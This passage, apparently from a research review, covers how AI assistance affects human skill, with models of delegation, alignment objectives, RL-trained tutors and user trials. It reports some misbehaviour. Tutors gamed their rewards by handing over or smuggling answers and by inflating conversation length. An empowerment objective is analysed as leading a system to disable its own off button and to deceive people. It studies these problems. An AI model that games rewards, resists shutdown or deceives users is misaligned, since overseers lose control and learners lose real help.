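When she adjusts her delegation as she goes, the two stable end states are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Between them is a saddle point at θ = θₐ and p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ), where she is as good as the AI and her practice exactly offsets her forgetting. This balance is unstable because if her skill slips a little, the AI does better than she does, so she delegates more, practises less and slips further. If her skill rises a little, she delegates less, practises more and improves further.

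The starting points that lead to the saddle itself form a curve that divides the rest into two regions. A learner who starts above the curve, delegating too much for her level of skill, ends with no skill, while one who starts below it ends with full skill. The curve rises with skill, so an expert can start out delegating more than a beginner without losing her skill. But even an expert will eventually lose it if she starts out relying on the AI heavily enough.

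The table shows the outcomes the equations predict for learners who all start with a skill of 0.4, with Δ = 2 and κ = 3.

| Starting delegation | AI's skill | Final skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, free to change | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30%, free to change | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20%, free to change | 0.7 | 0 |
| 30%, fixed | any | 0.54 |

The learner in the second row improves at first. Her skill reaches about 0.43 before her growing reliance outweighs her practice.

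The first and third rows show the effect of a more capable AI. The AI's skill appears only in the second equation, where it determines how good the learner must become before she starts to delegate less. With an AI at 0.5, the learner in the first row passes that level while still doing most tasks herself. With an AI at 0.7, she delegates more and more, and her skill starts to fall before it reaches 0.5. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never moves a learner from the low-skill region to the high-skill one. As the AI approaches perfection, the low-skill region grows to cover almost every starting point.

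A short trial would miss this because the AI reduces errors at first. The learner in the second row starts with an average error of 0.33 with the AI, compared with 0.36 without it. Over time, her error would have fallen towards 0 without the AI, but with it she ends at 0.25, the AI's level. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the early advantage eventually disappears for good for anyone who starts below the AI's level, though a more capable AI can make the apparent advantage last much longer.

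The AI therefore helps the learner under one baseline and harms her under the other. If the designer keeps measuring what the learner can do alone, the AI's benefit on each delegated task grows from 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 at the start to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 at the end, so it is most valuable by that measure once she has lost all her skill. Compared with a world in which she never used AI, it has left her worse off by 0.25.

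### The assumptions behind the model

The model assumes that without AI, every learner eventually becomes perfect and so overtakes any AI with a skill below 1. The result about long-run performance depends on this assumption. If a learner's skill could never exceed 0.6, she would always do worse than an AI at 0.7 and would delegate more and more. She would lose her skill, but her results would be better than she could have achieved alone. This case seems more realistic for a task like proving theorems, where AI systems have outperformed the best mathematicians on some famous problems. Since the work gets better in this case, the objection to the AI would be that she no longer does it herself.

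The learner also responds only to how well the AI does compared with her, and places no value on her future skill. To model a learner who does value it, Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty for each task she delegates. A penalty of 0.16 makes an AI at 0.7 as attractive as one at 0.5, because 0.3² + 0.16 = 0.5². This returns the learner in the third row to full skill. Penalizing AI-written work that a teacher detects has a similar effect. By contrast, learners who overestimate the AI are more likely to end with low skill.

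The main version of the model assumes that she learns nothing from the AI's answers and that unused skill decays to zero. If she learns from the answers at the same rate as she forgets, the low end state rises to half the AI's skill. Huang and Vishnoi also tried noisy feedback, uneven AI performance and several skills at once, and found two end states each time, although for some versions they relied on simulations instead of proofs. They describe the model as qualitative and haven't fitted it to data from real learners. Under the model, learners who start on opposite sides of the curve should move further apart, which a long enough study could test.

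Results about how AI assistance affects skill depend heavily on a model's assumptions. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more assistance shifts the long-run distribution of skill downwards. This happens because the model treats assistance and effort as perfect substitutes, so assistance automatically reduces effort, which lowers skill. A tutor that made students work harder would break this assumption.

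*The enrichment paradox* (2026) also links a person's ability to the share of tasks they delegate, and adds social pressure from other people's delegation. It concludes that once ability is near zero, removing the AI can't restore it, because the model multiplies the rate of learning by existing ability. That would mean someone with no ability can't learn, but every mathematician was once unable to prove theorems. Huang and Vishnoi's model also makes learning slow near zero, yet a learner with any skill left recovers fully if she stops delegating. *The enrichment paradox* compares its predictions with measured declines in four fields, but gives each field its own rate of decay. For endoscopy, a rate of 0.02 a week over 12 weeks gives a decline of 1 − e^(−0.24), or 21%, which matches what researchers measured. Simple forgetting would fit equally well, so the comparison doesn't test whether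 the loss is permanent.

### The preferences a person would have had

If an assistant can change what people want, a designer might judge it by what they would have wanted without it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this proposal alongside seven other objectives. In their framework, a person's state of mind can change over time, and each state of mind k has its own reward function Rₖ for rating what the system does. They call the proposal "natural shifts reward". In simplified form, the system's total score is

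Σₜ Σₖ P(state of mind k at time t, if the system had done nothing) · Rₖ(what happens at time t)

The system's score at each moment is thus the average rating from the states of mind the person might have been in without it.

One of their examples shows the appeal of judging a system by the preferences a person would have had without it. An AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one is worth +100. If the system maximises the ratings Bob gives at the time, it will convert him whenever it has at least three rounds, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Without the system, Bob would have kept his original preferences. Judged by those, every conspiracy theory is worth −100, so the system should show him none.

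The same objective fails Derek, a character in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet. Without the assistant, he would have kept his ambition, so the preferences the objective uses favour a life of poetry. Under the objective, the assistant should therefore make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then rate every moment at −10. The objective doesn't count his misery because he would never have felt it without the assistant.

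Clickbait causes a related failure. It pleases users at first but makes them lose trust in the recommendations. Without the system's influence, they would have kept that trust and would still rate clickbait highly. The objective uses these counterfactual ratings, so it keeps rewarding clickbait after the real users have become disillusioned.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that an assistant with this objective can't aim to improve people's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. If a student would have been content to memorise proofs all her life, an assistant that leads her to care about understanding them gets no credit for the change. There is also no way to observe the preferences she would have had without the assistant.

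Stricter objectives avoid unwanted influence but leave the system little to do. One requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. Another, ParetoUD, requires that the person, in every state of mind they could reach, rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies this requirement. A good teacher could also fail it if some version of the student would have preferred to be left alone.

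The mathematics also doesn't determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that the numbers in Bob's example could also describe a change most people would welcome. A student who hates her first abstract proofs and comes to love them could have the same ratings as Bob. Their small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows people's preferences and how they change, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

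### Valuing people's power directly

The main reply is to stop comparing people with their unaided selves and reward the assistant for what they are able to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective of this kind, and develop it further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For each goal g that a person might have, the AI system estimates C_g, the probability that she would reach it, with a discount for delay. With the parameter they recommend, her power in bits is

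I = log₂ Σ_g (C_g)²

Someone who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has a power of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so two goals she can reach with certainty give her 1 bit, whereas four goals with a 50% chance each give her 0.

Because this formula subtracts no baseline, the system can't increase its reward by making a person less capable so that her gain looks larger. The system doesn't try to work out what she wants, because Heitzig and Potham think people's preferences change and that nobody can reliably identify them. Since it considers all the goals she might have, it gains nothing just by persuading her to want something easier. In all five training runs in a small simulated room, a robot with this objective learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way of a person whose goal it didn't know.

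But the probability C_g includes the help that the AI system will give. Suppose the student from the two-term example might want any of three results, and has a 0.9 chance of achieving each with the assistant. Ignoring delay, her power is log₂(3 × 0.9²), or 1.28 bits, whether the assistant taught her or gave her answers, so the objective scores the two equally, as a frozen baseline does.

As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people's power. In a milder version, the assistant assumes a 10% chance that it will simply stop working. Her success rates are then 0.89 after teaching and 0.85 after answers, and her power is 1.25 bits after teaching and 1.12 bits after answers, so the assistant should teach. But the remedy works by bringing back the world without the assistant, so the designer again has to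 decide what that world is like and how much weight to give it.

A designer could instead add "a proof that she found herself" to the list of goals. Handing her a proof would then reduce her power by making this goal harder to reach. But the objective would still depend on a definition of authorship, because the system would need one to recognise when she had reached the goal.

Counting the AI system's help towards people's power has other consequences. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the system usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently remove the power it gives them. It may also deceive people about one another when false beliefs help them reach their goals. For example, it could tell each member of a study group that the others have prepared, so that they all come and work. When it does research for people, it may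 make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do.

The objective also depends on the system's own model of how people behave, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate one. An assistant that overestimates how well students choose would also overestimate their power. Another problem is performative prediction, in which a forecast changes what it describes. If the assistant helps a student because it predicts she will fail without help, its help may make the prediction true. The paper suggests asking the model counterfactual questions as a possible solution, but this again raises the difficulties of knowing what one person would have done.

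An assistant that gives one person more power can take power from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated rooms of five by five squares, where an assistant could move boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. The paper measured empowerment by how much a person's actions influence the state of the room three steps later. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Some blocked the bystander with boxes, and others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not increase the user's empowerment.

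When the assistant could also freeze the bystander for a few steps, an assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for one that maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues define these losses relative to an assistant that moves at random, so their measure needs a baseline too. In further tests, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where there had been a loss, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

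Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone affected and gives extra weight to those with the least power. At their recommended setting, no gain for one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. This would protect a bystander who has almost no options left, though it allows many trades in which someone loses less than that. They call for independent testing of the whole approach and for trials with real people in large environments.

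Definitions of power also differ. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, defines empowerment by whether people's judgements and actions fit their own values. It accepts that technology can change people's behaviour and weaken a skill without disempowering them. By that definition, a student who would rather spend her time on something else could let the assistant write every proof and lose no power, even if she could no longer write one herself.

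## Assistants trained and tested on simulated people

AI tutors are the clearest case of developers training a system on an objective of this kind. The developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses, each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A second language model plays the student, so developers can run thousands of conversations and score the tutor on how well the student solves problems afterwards.

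### Why telling the answer paid

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor called TutorRL on maths problems. The student was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. After each conversation it attempted the same problem again several times, with everything the tutor had written still in view. The reward was

s − λ · L

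s is the share of those attempts that were correct, and λ is the size of a penalty. L is 1 if a language model judge rejected the tutoring, usually because the tutor had revealed the solution, and 0 otherwise.

Under this reward, the tutor can score well by telling the student the solution, because the student can copy it. Suppose guiding questions would bring the student's success rate to 0.5 and telling would bring it to 1. Guiding then earns 0.5 and telling earns 1 − λ, so guiding earns more only if λ is above 0.5. On a harder problem, where guidance brings the rate only to 0.2, λ has to be above 0.8. But a very high λ discourages the tutor from giving any hint that a judge might mistake for the solution.

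| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Tutors trained with little or no penalty gave away solutions even when instructed not to. Some gave them away as questions, such as "2+3=?" when only that sum remained. The results don't vary smoothly with λ. The tutor at λ = 1.25 did better on both measures than the one at λ = 1, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also matter.

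The formula contains no baseline. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues subtract the student's earlier success rate only when they report results. Omitting it from the formula makes little difference to training, which compares eight conversations about the same problem, because subtracting the same number from all eight would not change their order.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that copying would no longer help. Their tutor, EDUARDO, comes in four sizes, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, and they trained each one against the same Llama student. Training on one problem goes as follows:

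1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the problem with different numbers or a different story. For example, a question about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 becomes the same question about 34,034.
2. The student attempts the new version 16 times before any conversation. It solved the question about 34,034 three times, so p = 3/16, or 0.19. The tutor never sees this number.
3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem, with at most ten turns for the student.
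4. The training program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)". The student attempts the new version 16 more times, with only its own side of the conversation to look at. The share it gets right is q.
5. The gain is (q − p)/(1 − p) if the student improved, and q − p if it didn't.

If the student now solves the new version 9 times out of 16, the gain is (9/16 − 3/16)/(13/16) = 6/13, or 0.46. If the student solves it only twice, the gain is −1/16, or −0.06. The program reduces positive gains when the tutor's writing or reasoning is too long.

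The conversation must also pass two gates, which another language model judges by majority vote. One requires the tutor's mathematics to be correct, and the other forbids handover. If it fails either gate, the reward is −0.2, however much the student gained.

A tutor fails the handover gate if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. Phrasing the method as a question ("what do you get when you factor out x?") still counts as naming it. The hint to count the whole numbers with no large prime factor would therefore fail before the student's first attempt but could pass after it. The conversation shows whether the student has tried, so the judge doesn't need an estimate of what she would have done alone.

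Hiding the tutor's messages leaves a loophole that some tutors used during development. They told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer remained in the student's own turns. The gate for correct mathematics also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates the answer in this way.

### Why the tutor could not lower the baseline

A tutor that can influence a re-measured baseline may gain by keeping its student weak. EDUARDO can't do this, because the program stores p before the tutor writes anything. It also can't do lasting harm, because the simulated student's parameters never change and it keeps no memory between conversations, so it starts every problem with the same ability. A real student would start next week's exercise changed by this week's conversation.

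Macina and colleagues also didn't instruct the student to act confused. It gets problems wrong because it can't solve them, so the tutor can't produce a gain by getting it to stop pretending.

The baseline affects this reward less than the formula suggests, because for any given problem a higher q means a higher gain whatever p is. It mainly determines where zero lies, which affects the discount for length and the comparison with the −0.2 for a failed gate. Oddly, a tutor whose questions lower the student's success rate by more than 0.2 would have scored better by handing over the solution.

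It also leaves out what the student gains from its own practice. The student has written nothing when the program measures p, but by the second test it has several turns of its own work to draw on. The untrained tutor with 4 billion parameters often reasoned past a length limit, so 70% of its messages reached the student empty, yet the student still gained 0.10. The student gained 0.13 and 0.14 with two older tutors that gave it the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations, and between 0.19 and 0.29 with competent tutors. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. Comparing each tutor with one that sends only blank messages would separate the tutor's contribution from the student's.

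### Removing the gates

To find out what each part of the design does, Macina and colleagues retrained the smallest tutor with one part removed at a time. The last column shows how often a separate model scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's at the same point in a recorded lesson.

| Version of the tutor | Gain | Handover | Preferred to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
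| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, and the student gained almost as much as before. The student's gain levelled off at about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it. Handing over the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it.

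The 13% in the third row is unreliable because that version sent many empty messages and 40% of its conversations were cut short. Each row also comes from a single training run.

If the student does equally well on a new problem either way, telling may not harm this simulated student's learning. But a person might learn less from copying, and the student still didn't solve the original problem. The gain measures neither of these, so a gain reward failed to protect authorship even with a carefully built baseline. The rule against handover did more to protect it, although that rule uses no counterfactual.

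That rule didn't entirely stop models from handing over the solution. The largest version of EDUARDO did so in 9% of conversations, the same as before training. The rate fell most for a model with 14 billion parameters, from 98% to 32%.

Training also changed how the tutor taught. In a separate test, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the largest tutor's moves, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The reward has no term for justification, but justifying a step makes the student write down reasoning that it can use in the second test.

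Requests for the student to work independently disappeared. Good teachers withdraw support gradually, so that a student learns to manage without them. The benefit takes several problems to appear, and each training conversation covers only one. Longer training with a student that remembers could reward this gradual withdrawal, but the designer would then have to choose between a frozen and a re-measured baseline.

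### Judging conduct without a baseline

The success of the gates suggests we might drop the counterfactual and judge only what the assistant does. The simplest such rule is that the assistant must never give the answer. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 150 moments when real chemistry students got stuck. A language model told only to act as a tutor gave the answer directly in 50.7% of its replies. When it was also told to guide the student instead of answering, it never gave even a partial answer, and it asked a question every time.

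One student thought the average atomic mass of a mixture of two isotopes would be greater than the mass of either. The model that couldn't answer replied with two more questions about fractions and masses. The tutor the students had actually used had much more detailed instructions. Its reply stated that the average had to lie between the two masses, followed by a question about how to use that fact. This tutor's replies were generally more varied, but it also ran on a different model, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

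Ahtisham and colleagues also studied 1,260 real sessions with the detailed tutor. When a student first got stuck, a question from the tutor's script was associated with a 20-percentage-point higher chance of a fully correct next reply. By the fourth stuck turn in a row, that advantage had fallen to 3 points, while the advantage of addressing the student's mistake had risen from 5 points to 12. Before students left early, the tutor had often kept asking them for concepts they couldn't supply.

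These are correlations, and students who are still stuck after four turns differ from those who have just got stuck. Even so, they suggest that an assistant could use the number of consecutive failures as a practical substitute for the unaided success rate. A student who has failed four times in a row is probably less likely to succeed alone than one who has failed once, and the assistant can count failures without estimating what the student would have done without help. A permission rule could allow more help after each failure, whereas a flat ban treats both students alike.

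It may also leave students with too little help. In the tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, Google's tutoring model LearnLM 2.0 gave away the solution in only 0.9% of conversations, but the student's success rate rose by just 4.3 points. Those tests reward giving students the answer, so they overstate how much students lose when a tutor holds back.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor on ratings from a judge model that reads the whole conversation. The judge scores the tutor on accuracy, completeness, not giving away answers, keeping the difficulty manageable, asking guiding questions, getting students to reflect on their thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. None of these scores is measured against how the student would have done without the tutor. According to a separate judge, training raised the score for not giving away answers from 41.1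 to 76.5 out of 100, and the average score from 69.1 to 84.2.

In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred PEARL to the untrained model about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half. But they preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to PEARL, even though GPT-5.1 scored only 51.6 for not giving away answers, so they evidently care about other things as well.

Rubrics can also reward the appearance of good teaching. As reinforcement learning on the rubric raised PEARL's ratings, its conversations grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, until Chang and colleagues added a penalty for length. The judge model agreed with teachers about which of two conversations was better in 82% of cases, but in only 69% of the closest cases.

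*HumanAgencyBench* uses rubrics to score general assistants. For each of six behaviours, 25 models answered 500 questions written by a language model. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer by deducting points from ten.

| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | accept a user's unusual priorities | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | point out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
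| Defer important decisions | leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | guide the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | decline to be the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

In the learning test, a model loses seven points for giving the final answer and five for giving a method that needs no thought from the user. Models typically explained every step and then gave the answer, although the user had asked them not to.

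More capable models didn't reliably score higher. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at accepting unusual priorities. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current assistants.

The learning test avoids the counterfactual differently from the gates. The user says which part of the work they want to do themselves, so the assistant needn't predict whether they could do it, but this protects only users who think to say so.

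The test also depends on contested judgements about what supports human agency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average rating of the others was only 0.32. *HumanAgencyBench* warns developers not to use its scores as training targets.

### How simulated students differ from people

Simulated students make many of these experiments affordable, but they imitate real students poorly. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict what middle-school pupils would write next in online maths lessons with human tutors. In one test, GPT-4.1 received nearly the same instructions that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used for a simulated student. When the real pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one about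 2% of the time. Models trained on real pupils' messages did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even with a summary of how the pupil behaved in that same lesson, GPT-4.1 reached only 19%.

Nobody knows how high these figures could go, because a pupil who faced the same question again might make a different mistake. Models working from instructions alone also gave too many correct answers and wrote too formally. Where one pupil wrote "yes", a model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Models trained on real messages sounded more natural, but they wrote in much the same way for every pupil.

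The student that trained EDUARDO is a small language model that makes real mistakes, but a tutor that learns to correct them may not be as good at correcting a child's misunderstanding of fractions. EDUARDO's teaching scored well with a different simulated student, and PEARL improved on its untrained version with three simulated students. These results make it less likely that either tutor merely exploited the quirks of one simulator, but all the students were language models.

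A simulated student can also look realistic but respond to help differently from a real student. Experts who compared replies from PEARL's simulated student with real ones told them apart only 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but that test doesn't measure how much a person would learn from a given hint. If the simulated student learns too easily, q is too high, and the tutor gets credit for hints that would leave a person stuck. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, call for direct tests of how simulated students change after different kinds of help. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation is valid only if its designers specify what the student knows and how that changes.

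*StudentSim* (2026) trains a simulator for this purpose and uses it to train a chess tutor. The simulated player reads the tutor's advice and chooses a new move, which the chess program Stockfish rates. The resulting tutor received better ratings than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. On its own, this rating would also reward a tutor for just naming the best move. The simulator represents players in general, not any particular player.

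The features that protect EDUARDO's baseline also limit what its results can show. A student that forgets every conversation can't come to depend on its tutor, but it also never gets bored, puts off starting, or decides that proofs aren't worth the trouble. Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found that 10 measured learning in real people. Only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the 88 had other aims, but only 10 of the 62 with an explicit teaching strategy measured learning.

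## Experiments in which people lose access to the AI

Unlike the simulated students in these training runs, who forget each conversation, real students remember, and researchers can find out how much help has changed them by taking it away. They randomly assign people to practise with or without an AI, then test everyone without it. Random assignment should make the two groups equally able on average at the start. The control group, which never has the AI, provides the baseline, and the gap between the groups on the final test estimates how much the AI has changed the unaided success rate.

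People in the control group also practise and usually improve. If the AI group does worse on the test, its members may have lost some ability or gained less than they would have by working alone.

### Fractions after GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials with a total of 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. For the first 12 problems, the AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

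The second trial repeated the first with changes, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table shows the average shares of the final problems that people solved and skipped.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group, control | Skipped: AI group, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 0.57, 0.74 | 0.20, 0.11 |
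| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.10, 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.08, 0.01 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second trial.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in the first trial. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems or failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because GPT-5 could get even the weakest of them past the cutoff. The remaining control group was therefore probably better at fractions. If we assume that everyone they dropped would have solved none of the final problems, both full groups average about 0.55 and the gap disappears.

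In the second trial, everyone did three easy problems alone before the AI appeared, and Liu and colleagues dropped only those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. The exclusion rates were similar, at 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, containing worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost the AI, so a sudden change of screen couldn't explain the result. These changes make the second trial's figures more trustworthy. The gap was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first trial, and 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems (0.78 against 0.85).

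A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the gap reflects both weaker skill and less persistence. Among attempted problems, the solve rates in the second trial were about 0.79 with earlier AI help and 0.83 without. An assistant can thus lower someone's unaided success rate partly by making them more likely to give up. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, and that people who always have help never find out what they can do alone, but they didn't test either explanation. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping, so people may persist longer in an examination.

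In both fraction trials, one of the three final problems had already come up during practice. The control group had worked on it themselves, while some of the AI group had presumably just copied the answer. Part of the gap may therefore reflect memory of that one problem.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used GPT-5. The 189 people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 82 who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%, and skipped 5%.

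Participants chose what to ask for, so this result doesn't establish that hints do no harm. The 37 people who said they hadn't used GPT-5 scored 0.89, well above the control group, who had also worked alone. Merely having access to a chatbot is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, so they were probably more skilled or more determined from the start. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems, but a test that short can't detect small differences in skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles in which people could get help on demand, also associates weaker learning with help that replaces a person's own reasoning.

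To compare kinds of help fairly, researchers must decide who gets which. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. About 50 classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

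The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some classes practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was also given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The control classes had only their textbooks and notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control classes averaged 0.284 in practice and 0.321 in the exam. The table shows how the other classes differed from them.

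| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the AI | +0.137 | +0.361 |
| Exam, without it | −0.054 | −0.004 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores practically unchanged. Pupils who had used GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less.

The two tutors differed in accuracy as well as in what they gave away. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But its reasoning errors on a practice problem had no significant effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem, and its arithmetic errors had at most a weak effect. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main cause was pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch". The trials by Liu and colleagues support this, because GPT-5 had the correct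 solutions and people still did worse afterwards.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write the full solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

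The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people in the control group ran out of time.

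Participants in this trial started with no knowledge of Trio. The AI group learned some, but less than they would have without the assistant. So the assistant helped them compared with a frozen baseline from before the session, but harmed them compared with the control group. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, because the control group ran into more errors and had to fix them.

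The researchers also watched screen recordings and grouped people by how they used the assistant. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, four who kept asking it to find or fix errors averaged 24%, and seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and as in the second fraction trial, people chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

The pilot studies showed how hard it can be to keep a control group from using AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Without such checks, an "unaided" success rate may include results from many people who used AI, which would make the AI's effect look smaller than it is.

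### Showing people what they have handed over

Another approach leaves the assistant's answers available but tries to change what people ask for. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 704 people in Britain, who practised ten fraction problems and then did six new ones alone. The assistant gave guidance by default and the complete answer only when explicitly asked.

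In one method, a language model gave the person written feedback after each practice problem. The short note covered how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding, but it didn't tell them how much help to ask for. The other method awarded ten points for a correct answer if the person had used no help or only guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. The points system resembles an authorship penalty applied to the person instead of the assistant, and it depends on how much help they took, not on what they could have done alone.

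| Condition | Problems where people asked for the full answer | Solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.65 |
| AI only | 18% | 0.62 |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 0.67 |
| AI with points | 15% | 0.58 |
| AI with both | 10% | 0.64 |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer. About as many people asked at least once with feedback as without it, but those with feedback were less likely to ask again on the next problem. Feedback also raised the odds of solving a test problem alone by about 50%, though the evidence for this is thin. The increase was significant in the one-sided test that Maier and colleagues had preregistered (p = 0.03), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 133% rise. People who received feedback did about as well as those who never had AI, so at best it prevented a loss.

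The points had no significant effect on either outcome. They discouraged people from consulting the assistant at all, even for guidance that might have taught them something, so charging points for help may reduce every kind of help people seek.

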